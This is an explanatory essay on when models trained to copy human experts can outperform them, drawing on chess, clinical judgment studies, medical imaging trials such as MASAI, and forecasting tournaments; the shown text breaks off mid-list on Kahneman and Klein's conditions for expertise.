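Selection can work even at temperature 1. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a copy that samples from this text is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of the time. If both write equally about everything, the copy scores only 60%.

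For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues proved that a copy can surpass both in this way only if the following average over the test questions is positive:

(a's reward − b's reward) × (a's share of the writing − b's share)

Selection works only if the people who are better at answering a question tend to be the ones who write about it, so it fails on subjects where the people who know the least are the most confident and write the most.

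Abreu and colleagues tested all three routes with invented facts, so their language models could not already know the answers. They took a large network of facts about people, places and jobs, and gave everything fictional names. Simulated experts, each with a mix of true and false beliefs, then wrote paragraphs for the models to learn from.

In the denoising test, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts. With 100 experts, a model that gave its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy was close to the experts'. This is close to a best case for voting, because each expert's false beliefs were, by design, random and independent of the others'.

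Abreu and colleagues propose selection as the remedy when non-experts share misconceptions. To test selection, they divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each expert correct beliefs about as little as 1% of the facts. The model still became almost perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. However, the false beliefs also appear to have been random for each expert, so the experiment did not directly test whether selection can overcome a shared misconception.

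Generalisation was harder. Each test question combined two facts known by different experts. For example, a question might ask for the birthplace of a company's founder when one expert knew the founder and another knew the birthplace. After training on 80,000 two-step examples that single experts could answer, the model got 34% of the new questions right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. Rephrasing the single facts in different ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down the step turns the problem into selection, because each half of the answer is known to at least one expert.

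They also say that their scheme leaves out *skill discovery*, in which a model develops an ability that cannot be built from its teachers' knowledge. An example from Go is the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero came to prefer through self-play.

### What a copy can learn that no teacher knows

Two years before the taxonomy, Cunningham's *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) described five ways a copy can beat people. Three closely match the taxonomy's routes, and two go beyond them.

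| Cunningham's mechanism | How the copy gains | Route in Abreu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | It gives the typical answer consistently, while people vary | Denoising |
| Specialisation | It answers each question like the people who write about that subject | Selection |
| Interpolation | It combines what different people know | Generalisation |
| Priors | It finds a pattern in people's records that they missed | No direct match |
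| Tacit knowledge | It learns what people can recognise but cannot explain or produce | No direct match |

Cunningham's model of interpolation reduces to simple algebra. Say there are three unknown numbers, a, b and c. One person has learned that a + b + c = 10 and a − b + c = 4, and can work out that b is 3. Another has learned that a + b + c = 10 and a + b − c = 6, and can work out that c is 2. Neither can calculate a − b − c. A computer that learns from both people's records can work out that a is 5 and so a − b − c is 0.

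Cunningham uses "priors" to mean the assumptions that people or computers use to generalise from what they have seen. A model with better assumptions could correct an error that everyone shares, provided people recorded their observations as well as their opinions. Suppose astronomers recorded where Venus appeared each night but believed a wrong theory about its movements. A model that learned the true pattern might still repeat the wrong theory if asked where Venus would be in June, but it might give the right position if asked to continue a sentence that began "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people in this way, although simple statistical models have beaten clinicians at some predictions.

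Tacit knowledge matters because people can often judge work that they could not produce. A model that learns to predict which texts persuade people can search for one they would find more persuasive than anything they could write. Cunningham cites a model trained on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he adds that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters looked for.

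Cunningham also distinguishes several meanings of "superhuman". A model's errors can be smaller than people's average error, the error of their averaged answer, or the error of the best single person. The strictest standard compares the model, on each question, with whoever answers that question best. Cunningham thinks that removing noise and combining specialists can meet every standard except the strictest, which would require interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. A chess model that plays the most popular move among its teachers could meet the strictest standard only in positions where that move is right and even the best teacher makes a mistake.

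### Does predicting people stop at human level?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting what someone will write can be much harder than writing it, which is a different reason to doubt that imitation stops at human level.

A web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer can choose 53 and 59 and multiply them to get 3,127, but a model that predicts the page from left to right reaches 3,127 first and has to factor it. With large enough primes, factoring becomes impossible in practice, though multiplying is still easy. Similarly, a scientist only has to report the result of an experiment, but a model that predicts the paper would have to work out the result in advance. Training therefore continues to reward better predictions after a model has reached human ability.

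Yudkowsky also distinguishes between making an error and predicting it. An actress who knows exactly which mistakes a character would make can perform them without being as error-prone as the character. Maia-3, a chess model introduced in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), is a limited example. It takes the players' ratings into account and predicts 57.1% of human moves in a standard test. To predict a weak player's blunder, it has to detect what makes the move tempting, but it then outputs the blunder.

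Several reviewers of Yudkowsky's post accepted that prediction has no ceiling at human level but objected to his claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". They replied that a task has no single difficulty, because difficulty depends on how well the task must be done. They added that knowing what a perfect predictor would need does little to show how close a real model will get to being one. Yudkowsky later endorsed a narrower reading, that the task leaves room to improve beyond human level, as many tasks do.

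On that reading the argument seems right, but it concerns what training rewards, not what the model produces for a user. A model that has learned to predict players rated 1000 will normally play like them. Lowering the temperature reveals one kind of hidden ability by removing errors that the players did not share, but it does not bring out a better move that the model might be able to identify but gives a low probability because hardly anyone would play it.

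### Building the vote into training

Lowering the temperature happens after training, but recent work tries to *sharpen* a model during training by moving more of its probability towards the answers it already favours. This work applies to tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a question can have many correct solutions and a user needs only one.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that behaviour cloning can fail at such tasks even if every demonstration is correct. Behaviour cloning tries to match how often an expert writes each correct solution, and those frequencies may be far more complicated than the standard that makes a solution correct. They proposed learning that standard instead, and proved that their method does almost as well as the expert. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) considered that method too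 slow to be practical and suggested a simpler one in *Entropy Regularization*.

One example shows how copying can go wrong. Every question has three possible answers, the first two are correct, and the expert picks one of those two at random. Training can select a model that gives each correct answer a probability of 50%, or one of many models that give one correct answer 62.5%, the other correct answer 12.5% and the wrong answer 25%. These models differ in which correct answer they favour on each question. If no question appears twice in the training data, one of them will happen to favour the expert's choice every time. Its average loss is 0.47, compared with 0.69 for the model that is never wrong. Behaviour cloning therefore selects a model that is wrong a quarter of the time, even though the expert it copies is always right.

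Dhanakshirur and colleagues correct for this by adding a penalty to the loss:

−log p(expert's answer) + λ × entropy

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the model that is never wrong has an entropy of 0.69 and the others have 0.90, so any λ above about 1.1 results in training selecting the model that is never wrong.

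In their experiments, the penalty raised a small language model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 49.1% to 58.2%, and on basic programming tasks from 52.7% to 57.1%. A larger model improved from 42.0% to 47.2% on competition mathematics. All these models chose the most likely next word at each step, so the gains were in addition to those from a low temperature. The gains largely disappeared when the training examples contained final answers without worked solutions.

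These gains are measured against ordinary copying. The model could not have been more accurate than the experts' demonstrations, which were all correct. The method also depends on checking, both to establish that the demonstrations are correct and to find a suitable λ. On the programming tasks, a penalty of 6 lost most of the gain. If most experts made the same mistake, sharpening would make the model more likely to repeat it, as in the chess position with the popular blunder.

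### A rating of 1500, and how anyone knew

A rating of 1500 is modest. It is where Lichess players start, according to *Maia-2* (2024), which describes an earlier version of Maia-3. The strongest people are rated around 3000, according to Monroe and colleagues, and today's best programs are much stronger. By the rating formula, a player rated 1500 would score about one point in 5,000 games against someone rated 3000. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 were thus better than the players they learned from, but far from superhuman.

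A model can reach a higher level by copying better players. Monroe and colleagues note that networks that learned from strong chess programs have reached grandmaster strength without looking ahead. But those programs became strong through search and, in some cases, self-play, not by copying people. Zhang and colleagues write that their results show a model removing errors, and give no evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert.

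The experiment also relied on a success metric at almost every stage, although the models' training did not. It used ratings based on wins to choose which games to include, to show that the models had surpassed the players they learned from, and to find which temperatures worked. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also improved language models' answers to reading questions, but they did not compare those models with the people whose writing they had learned from.

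Without game results, the gain would have been hard to see. Cunningham warns that AI tests scored against people's answers can hide such gains. Suppose a panel of players rated below 1000 judged the copy's moves, and the panel's most common choice counted as correct. The copy would get full marks both in the position where 40% find the best move and in the one where 45% blunder. Stronger judges could tell the best move from the blunder, but without results nobody could be sure which judges were stronger.

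## Medicine: copying clinicians compared with predicting outcomes

The chess models surpassed the players they learned from by combining the moves of many players. A model of one person's judgment can also surpass that person, because people judge the same case differently at different times. Psychologists discovered this in the 1960s, partly by studying clinicians, using simple formulas as their models.

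Some medical tasks have a measure of success, but it is often slow and imperfect. A patient's later health may show whether a diagnosis was right, but this can take years, and treatment may change the outcome in the meantime. Developers can train a model on what doctors concluded (expert labels) or on what happened to the patients (outcome labels).

### A formula for each psychologist

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether anyone could improve a clinician's judgements without knowing which were right. One of his examples was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, who assesses callers and only occasionally learns what they went on to do. The psychologist may have a reasonable strategy but apply it inconsistently because of boredom, tiredness or distraction. A formula that applied the same strategy consistently might be more accurate.

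To test this, Goldberg needed cases with a known answer. He used records of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics, each diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. The patients had taken a personality test, the MMPI, which summarises a person's answers as a profile of scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the profiles and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg then did the following:

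1. For each psychologist, he found the 11 weights, one per test score, that made a weighted sum of the scores match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. The hospitals' diagnoses played no part in this step.
2. He used the weights to calculate a new rating for every patient. These ratings are the copy's judgements.
3. He correlated the psychologist's ratings and the copy's ratings with the hospitals' diagnoses. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and higher values mean greater accuracy.

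This is a simple kind of behaviour cloning, with squared differences in place of −log p.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical copy | 0.31 |
| Copy of the psychologists' averaged ratings | 0.33 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate copy | 0.43 |
| Formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

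Twenty-five of the 29 copies were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. When Goldberg built each copy using a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the copies were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. The gain was small, however, and even the best formula left most of the variation in diagnoses unexplained.

Averaging the psychologists' ratings improved accuracy more than copying a typical psychologist did. Averaging cancels independent errors, much like the majority vote in chess. A model that copied the averaged ratings was slightly less accurate than the averaged ratings themselves.

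The most accurate copy was nearly as accurate as the formula fitted to the diagnoses, but nobody could have identified it without the diagnoses. Goldberg found no relationship between how well a formula could predict a psychologist's ratings and how accurate the psychologist was. Copies of psychologists who agreed closely with the group did about as well as the group, while copies of the others tended to do either much better or much worse.

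The "true" diagnoses were also expert opinions. Dawes writes in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that they were based on more extensive information than the test profiles. The study therefore measured how well psychologists could predict the conclusions of clinicians who had more information. If both groups shared a mistaken idea of psychosis, the comparison would not have revealed it.

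### When a copy beats the clinician

The *lens model equation* shows what determines the result. It involves two formulas that use the same *cues*, which are pieces of information such as the 11 test scores. One is the weighted sum of the cues that best fits the outcomes. The other is the weighted sum that best fits the clinician's judgements, which is the copy. The equation is:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

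- **r** is the clinician's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the clinician's judgements and the outcomes.
- **Re** is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula fitted to them. It measures how predictable the outcomes are from a weighted sum of the cues.
- **Rs** is the correlation between the clinician's judgements and the copy's. It measures how closely the clinician sticks to a fixed weighting.
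- **G** is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It measures how well the clinician's weights match the right ones.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, in the outcomes and in the clinician's judgements.

The first part of the sum is the accuracy that comes from weighing the cues, and the second is accuracy that no weighted sum of them can capture. For example, a clinician may know that a high score on one scale matters only when another score is low, or may notice something the researchers did not record.

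The copy follows its own formula perfectly, so its Rs is 1. That makes the second term of the sum zero, and the copy's accuracy is G·Re.

Suppose Re is 0.6, Rs is 0.7 and G is 0.8. If C is 0, the clinician's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.34, and the copy's is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If C is 0.4, the equation's second term adds 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.71, or about 0.23, to the clinician's accuracy.

| | Accuracy if C = 0 | Accuracy if C = 0.4 |
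|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Copy of the clinician | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Formula fitted to outcomes | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The copy leaves out all of the clinician's departures from the fixed weighting, whether lapses of attention or good insights. In this example, the clinician beats the copy once C is above about 0.25, and beats the formula fitted to outcomes once C is above about 0.46.

The copy falls short of 0.60 because the clinician gives some cues the wrong weight, as the G of 0.8 shows. If a clinician believes that an irrelevant score is a sign of psychosis, the copy will treat it as one every time. More judgements from the same clinician would make the estimates of these weights more precise but would not correct them. Copying removes the clinician's inconsistency but keeps the mistaken beliefs, which only data on outcomes can correct.

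The psychologists in Goldberg's study averaged 0.68 for G, 0.77 for Rs and 0.08 for C, and Re was 0.46. Copying them gained about 0.07 through consistency and lost about 0.05 of valid judgement that the formula could not express. For the averaged ratings, Rs was 0.89 and C was 0.13, so copying gained about 0.04 and lost about 0.05. Averaging had already removed much of the noise while keeping insights that several psychologists shared.

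The loss of insight is partly a limitation of simple formulas. A modern neural network trained on enough of a clinician's past judgements could learn that one score matters only when another is low, but it would still learn the clinician's mistaken beliefs.

### How general the effect is

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined the equation with results from many studies. In this field, "bootstrapping" usually means replacing judges with formulas fitted to their judgements. Camerer concluded that bootstrapping improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people could use it blindly where outcomes are missing or vague, which is where they need it most.

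Later reviews support the general effect but leave more doubt about how well it holds for experts. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. Average accuracy was 0.55 for people and 0.64 for copies of them. Copies had a larger advantage when outcomes were more predictable and when the people were less consistent or less experienced. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.

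These averages are weaker evidence about hospitals than their size suggests, because 208 of the 259 tasks were laboratory experiments, and most of those gave people only two or three cues. Karelaia and Hogarth also calculated the copies' accuracy from the equation instead of testing the copies on new cases. After allowing for differences between tasks, they found that experts applied their weights more consistently than novices did, but the experts' weights were no closer to the right ones.

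*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers only tasks that resembled real decisions and gave people no feedback. Across 52 such tasks, copying raised accuracy by an average of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero.

In medicine, the average gain was about zero, but studies varied. Copies of nine physicians who assessed patients for coronary artery disease were more accurate than the physicians by 0.07. Two studies asked clinicians to estimate people's IQ from inkblot tests. The copies were more accurate than the clinicians by 0.05 in one study and less accurate by at least 0.14 in the other.

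Kaufmann and Wittmann then adjusted the results for measurement error and similar problems in the studies where they could. This raised the estimated gain in medicine from 0.01 to 0.35. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the adjustment, it is weak evidence of how much copying would help a real clinic. It seems safest to conclude that copying an individual expert often helps a little and sometimes does harm.

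### How little the copy takes from the expert

A copy that beats an expert may have captured little of the expert's skill. Dawes compared the copies from five studies with formulas that weighted each cue randomly but in the right direction. He also tried formulas that put the cues on a common scale and weighted them equally.

| Task | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
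|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades at Illinois, predicted by students there | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| An artificial task with ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

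Equal weights beat the copies in all five cases, and random weights beat them in three. The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same cues usually give similar answers. For two unrelated cues X and Y, for example, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing cues and at knowing whether each one should raise or lower a prediction, but bad at combining them. In these studies, a copy's advantage came mostly from adding up the cues consistently.

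The table also shows that a formula fitted to outcomes needs enough cases to work well. The fitted formula was clearly the best with 861 patients and 11 scores, but with only 90 students and 10 cues, it did worse than equal weights on new cases. Dawes recommends at least 15 or 20 cases per cue. When outcomes are scarce, experts' knowledge of the cues can be more useful than a fitted formula.

Dawes reports that only five of Goldberg's 29 psychologists beat equal weights and none beat the formula fitted to the diagnoses. This is his reply to the objection that the studies used the wrong experts and that averages hide a few brilliant ones. He adds that people who made this objection had not produced better judges in 25 years.

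In a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients, all of whom later died. They recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. According to Dawes, the overall ratings were almost uncorrelated with how long patients lived, but a formula that used the recorded features did predict survival. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures, replacing the pathologists with copies changed accuracy by only −0.01. The pathologists' observations contained useful information, but their overall ratings contained little useful judgement for a copy to make more consistent.

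Agreement among experts does not prevent this problem. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes early research in which corn judges agreed with one another about which ears were best. A formula reproduced their shared beliefs about good corn and matched their judgements well, but it barely predicted how much corn the seed would yield.

### Training on what doctors see

In the older studies, people chose the cues, but a neural network that reads medical images learns its own cues from the pixels, so doctors mainly contribute labels. Expert labels are often the easiest to get, because a doctor can grade an old image in minutes without tracing the patient to learn the outcome. Developers also use physicians' opinions, written as rubrics, to assess AI systems that answer medical questions.

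Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2018), in *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards*, studied labels for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade its severity from photographs of the back of the eye, and they often disagree. The researchers compared the majority decision of several ophthalmologists with the consensus that a panel of retinal specialists reached by discussing their disagreements.

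The majority detected only 83.8% of the cases that the panel judged to be moderate or worse disease, and it wrongly flagged 1.9% of the other images. Of the 193 disagreements, 36% arose because the majority had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Voting cannot correct an error that most of the specialists share, but in a discussion, a specialist who has spotted the sign can point it out to the others.

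The researchers trained a network on a large set of ordinary grades and used a small set of the panel's grades to tune it. The network scored 0.84 for agreement with the panel, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual ophthalmologists scored 0.80 to 0.84, and retinal specialists 0.82 to 0.91. A small number of careful expert labels can thus correct some errors in a much larger number of quick ones.

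The study still scored everything against expert labels, so it could show that the network matched a good panel of experts, but not that the network outperformed one.

### Training on what patients report

Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) used a different kind of label in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. Radiologists use X-rays to grade knee arthritis on a standard scale. Black patients in the United States tend to report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. One possible explanation is stress or another cause outside the knee.

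The researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their knee X-rays. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The researchers concluded that much of the unexplained pain comes from features within the knee that the standard grades leave out.

Training a network to copy the grades would not have rewarded learning those features. Combining more radiologists' grades would not necessarily have helped either, because they all used the same scale. The patients supplied a signal that Silver and Sutton would call grounded, like the report of someone who has eaten the cake, because it did not depend on the scale.

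However, reported pain is an imperfect measure of what is wrong with a knee, because it also depends on mood, sleep and how someone uses a pain scale. Predicting pain well also does not establish which patients an operation would help. Researchers would have to compare what happens to patients with and without the operation to learn that.

### The MASAI trial

Breast screening provides some of the strongest evidence on AI in medicine, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, because researchers have tested AI for this use in randomised trials. The largest question is whether AI helps find cancers that would otherwise cause harm, and answering it requires following women after screening.

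The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those scored as low or intermediate risk, and two read those scored as high risk. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

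Transpara learned partly from outcomes. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the developers trained it on more than 200,000 mammograms. These included over 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy (a pathologist's examination of a tissue sample) and earlier mammograms on which radiologists had missed a cancer. The regulatory summary for a closely related version, reproduced by Innolitics, also lists benign abnormalities and normal tissue as training examples.

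A biopsy result is partly an expert label and partly an outcome label. A pathologist still has to interpret the tissue, but the tissue is evidence that the radiologist did not have. Earlier mammograms on which radiologists missed the cancer are especially useful, because labels based on the later diagnosis train the system to look for what the radiologists overlooked. A system trained to copy the radiologists would learn to call those mammograms normal.

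The trial's main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported the results:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
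| Share of cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that the rate of interval cancers was not more than 20% higher with AI. The rate was 12% lower, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant.

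Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% less reading, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

The trial compared radiologists who had AI support with radiologists who did not, so it does not show how well Transpara would do alone. The combination might do better because the system and the radiologists miss different cancers, even if neither is better than the other. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the choice of labels, because the trial had no third group using the same system trained only on radiologists' opinions. Silver and colleagues made that kind of comparison in Go by training the same network on human games and on self-play.

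### Biases in outcome labels

Outcome labels can carry experts' mistakes too, because experts often decide whose outcome gets recorded. In another Swedish screening programme, described in *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram, and two radiologists then review the suspicious ones and choose which women to examine further. Only those women can have a biopsy, so if the radiologists miss a cancer, no biopsy will correct the mistake.

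German screening found about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two people read each mammogram. Suppose that 100 women have cancer and the readers find 70 of them. Another 20 are diagnosed within two years, and 10 take longer. If the labels come only from biopsies after screening, 30 women with cancer are labelled healthy. With two years of follow-up, the number falls to 10. If a model correctly identified cancer in any of these mislabelled women, both training and testing would treat its answer as an error.

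Following patients for longer creates a different problem, because an image may contain no sign of what happened later. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed screening mammograms from 119 women in Switzerland with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37. Some of the other 82 may have contained signs that people cannot see, and outcome labels could help a model find them. Others may have been normal when taken, and labelling those as cancer would train a model to find signs that aren't there.

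A biopsy can also correctly identify a cancer that grows too slowly ever to harm the patient. Finding such a cancer is called *overdiagnosis*. Overdiagnosis could inflate the sensitivity that the MASAI trial reported, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. Every harmless cancer that the AI helped to find would raise this percentage without helping anyone. The European position paper considers overdiagnosis unlikely to explain the result, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is some reassurance, but a small invasive cancer can also be harmless.

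Decisions based on a prediction can also change the outcome. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects certain customers to tip badly, serves them less attentively and receives a small tip. In medicine, acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome. If doctors recognise a dangerous infection and treat it immediately, most patients recover, and a model trained on survival could learn that the infection is mild. To replace the doctors' judgement, a model would have to predict what would happen without it, but the records only cover patients under the doctors' care.

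The MASAI trial avoided part of this problem. Researchers randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support, then counted interval cancers, those that came to light after screening, in both groups. These included cancers that every reader had missed, which made them a much more independent check than biopsies after screening alone. The check took nearly five years, from the first mammograms in April 2021 to the publication of the interval cancer results in January 2026.

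## Forecasting: finding the experts by keeping score

A forecasting tournament produces results much sooner than the MASAI trial did. It can compare thousands of people in less than a year because its organisers ask about events whose outcomes will soon be known. They can then identify good forecasters from their scores, without having to judge anyone's credentials or reasoning.

Credentials can be a poor guide to forecasting skill. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). From 1987 to 2003, he collected forecasts from experts of various kinds and compared them with what happened. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that many of the experts did worse than chance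 and all did worse than simple formulas.

### The Brier score

Most tournaments measure accuracy with the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question, it is:

(p − y)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

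The score rewards people for reporting what they really think. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability b but reports p, the score they should expect is:

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first term on the right is zero only if p equals b. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely should therefore expect a score of 0.16 for saying 80%, 0.20 for saying 100% and 0.25 for saying 50%.

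The last term, b(1 − b), remains even for an honest forecaster, and it is largest for events that could easily go either way. A good forecaster who answers hard questions can therefore get a worse score than a poor one who answers easy questions. To correct for this, researchers often compare each forecaster's score with other people's scores on the same question.

All Brier scores given here are on a scale from 0 to 1. Some studies use a version that is twice as large.

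### Skill and luck

If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin flips, about one of them will get all ten right, because each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. A ranking based on those ten flips would put that person at the top. On the next ten flips, they would probably get about five right.

Forecasters differ in skill, but whoever comes first in a large group has usually also been lucky, so their next score tends to be closer to the average. Asking more questions reduces the influence of luck, and a second round with new questions shows how much of the first ranking was due to skill.

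### The Good Judgment Project

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament with both features. Five research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for hundreds of world events, most of them between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers online.

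*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes how the project chose its experts. A season lasted about nine months and included more than 100 questions. Anyone who skipped a question received the median score for it, so people could not climb the ranking by answering only easy questions. At the end of the season, the project named the top 2% in each experimental group "superforecasters" and invited them to work together in teams the following season.

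*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that the superforecasters' accuracy stayed high for two years in a row, although the researchers had expected it to fall back towards the average. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% kept their status from one year to the next. If the rankings had been pure luck, about 2% would have. The best superforecaster in the second year had a Brier score of 0.07. Someone who always said 80% and was right 80% of the time would have scored 0.16, roughly the middle of the field.

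These results overstate how much skill the project found through ranking alone, because it also gave superforecasters better conditions. They had strong teammates to share news and arguments with, and even ordinary teams were 23% more accurate than individuals.

In a cleaner test, Atanasov and Himmelstein took 515 of the project's forecasters who had worked alone and randomly split each person's questions into two halves. Accuracy on one half correlated at 0.74 with accuracy on the other. Rankings were less stable over time, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between consecutive seasons, although Kokotajlo gives a figure of 0.65 for consecutive years. Forecasting skill is real on any of these figures, but a forecaster's ranking in one year only partly predicts their ranking in the next.

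Mellers and colleagues found support for four explanations of the superforecasters' success: their abilities and ways of thinking, skills specific to forecasting, motivation, and a stimulating environment. They concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". The clearest evidence that training helps is an experiment in which the project gave randomly selected volunteers about an hour of material on reasoning with probabilities. The trained volunteers were more accurate in all four years.

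The project chose the 2% threshold. The forum post *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* points out that nothing in the results suggests a natural division between superforecasters and everyone else.

### Signs of skill before the outcomes arrive

Organizers of a tournament with questions about the next century can't wait for the answers before deciding which forecasters to rely on. Atanasov and Himmelstein therefore tested how well other signals identified accurate forecasters. They measured each signal on one half of a person's questions, or with a separate test or survey, and compared it with the person's accuracy on the other half.

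| Signal | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions (requires outcomes) | 0.74 |
| Forecasts close to the crowd's | 0.60 |
| First forecasts close to the crowd's | 0.52 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Changing forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Confident first forecasts | 0.15 |
| Test of political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Questionnaire on open-mindedness | 0.10 |
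| Advanced degree | about 0 |
| Rating oneself an expert on the question | 0.00 |

Forecasters' behavior was more informative than their descriptions of themselves. Frequent small changes to a forecast were a better sign of an open mind than answers to a questionnaire about open-mindedness. Forecasters who described themselves as conscientious were slightly less accurate than the rest. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts who drew on many ideas judged probabilities better than those committed to one big idea, but that distinction predicted almost nothing among the volunteers.

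The best signal that needed no outcomes was closeness to the crowd. It is measured like a Brier score, with the crowd's combined forecast in place of the outcome. If the crowd says 70%, a forecast of 60% scores 0.01 and one of 20% scores 0.25. This works because a crowd's combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members', so people far from it are usually wrong.

Scoring forecasters by their closeness to the crowd also penalises anyone who is right when the crowd is wrong. Atanasov and Himmelstein warn that such scores may miss accurate forecasters with unusual views, and they cite a study of 175 forecasters in which the scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones. When the researchers combined several signals, confidence provided useful information that closeness alone did not. The most promising forecasters started near the crowd but gave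 somewhat more extreme probabilities.

The correlation of 0.60 comes from a crowd whose members had been receiving Brier scores and so had a chance to correct their mistakes. It is a much weaker guide to how far to trust closeness to the majority in a field where nobody has ever received a score.

### When experience produces expertise

Years of experience can produce skill or just confidence. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, published in 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to establish which to expect. Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions quickly, while Kahneman had studied confident people who made systematic errors. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

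- **Regular patterns:** the situation contains clues that reliably indicate what will happen.
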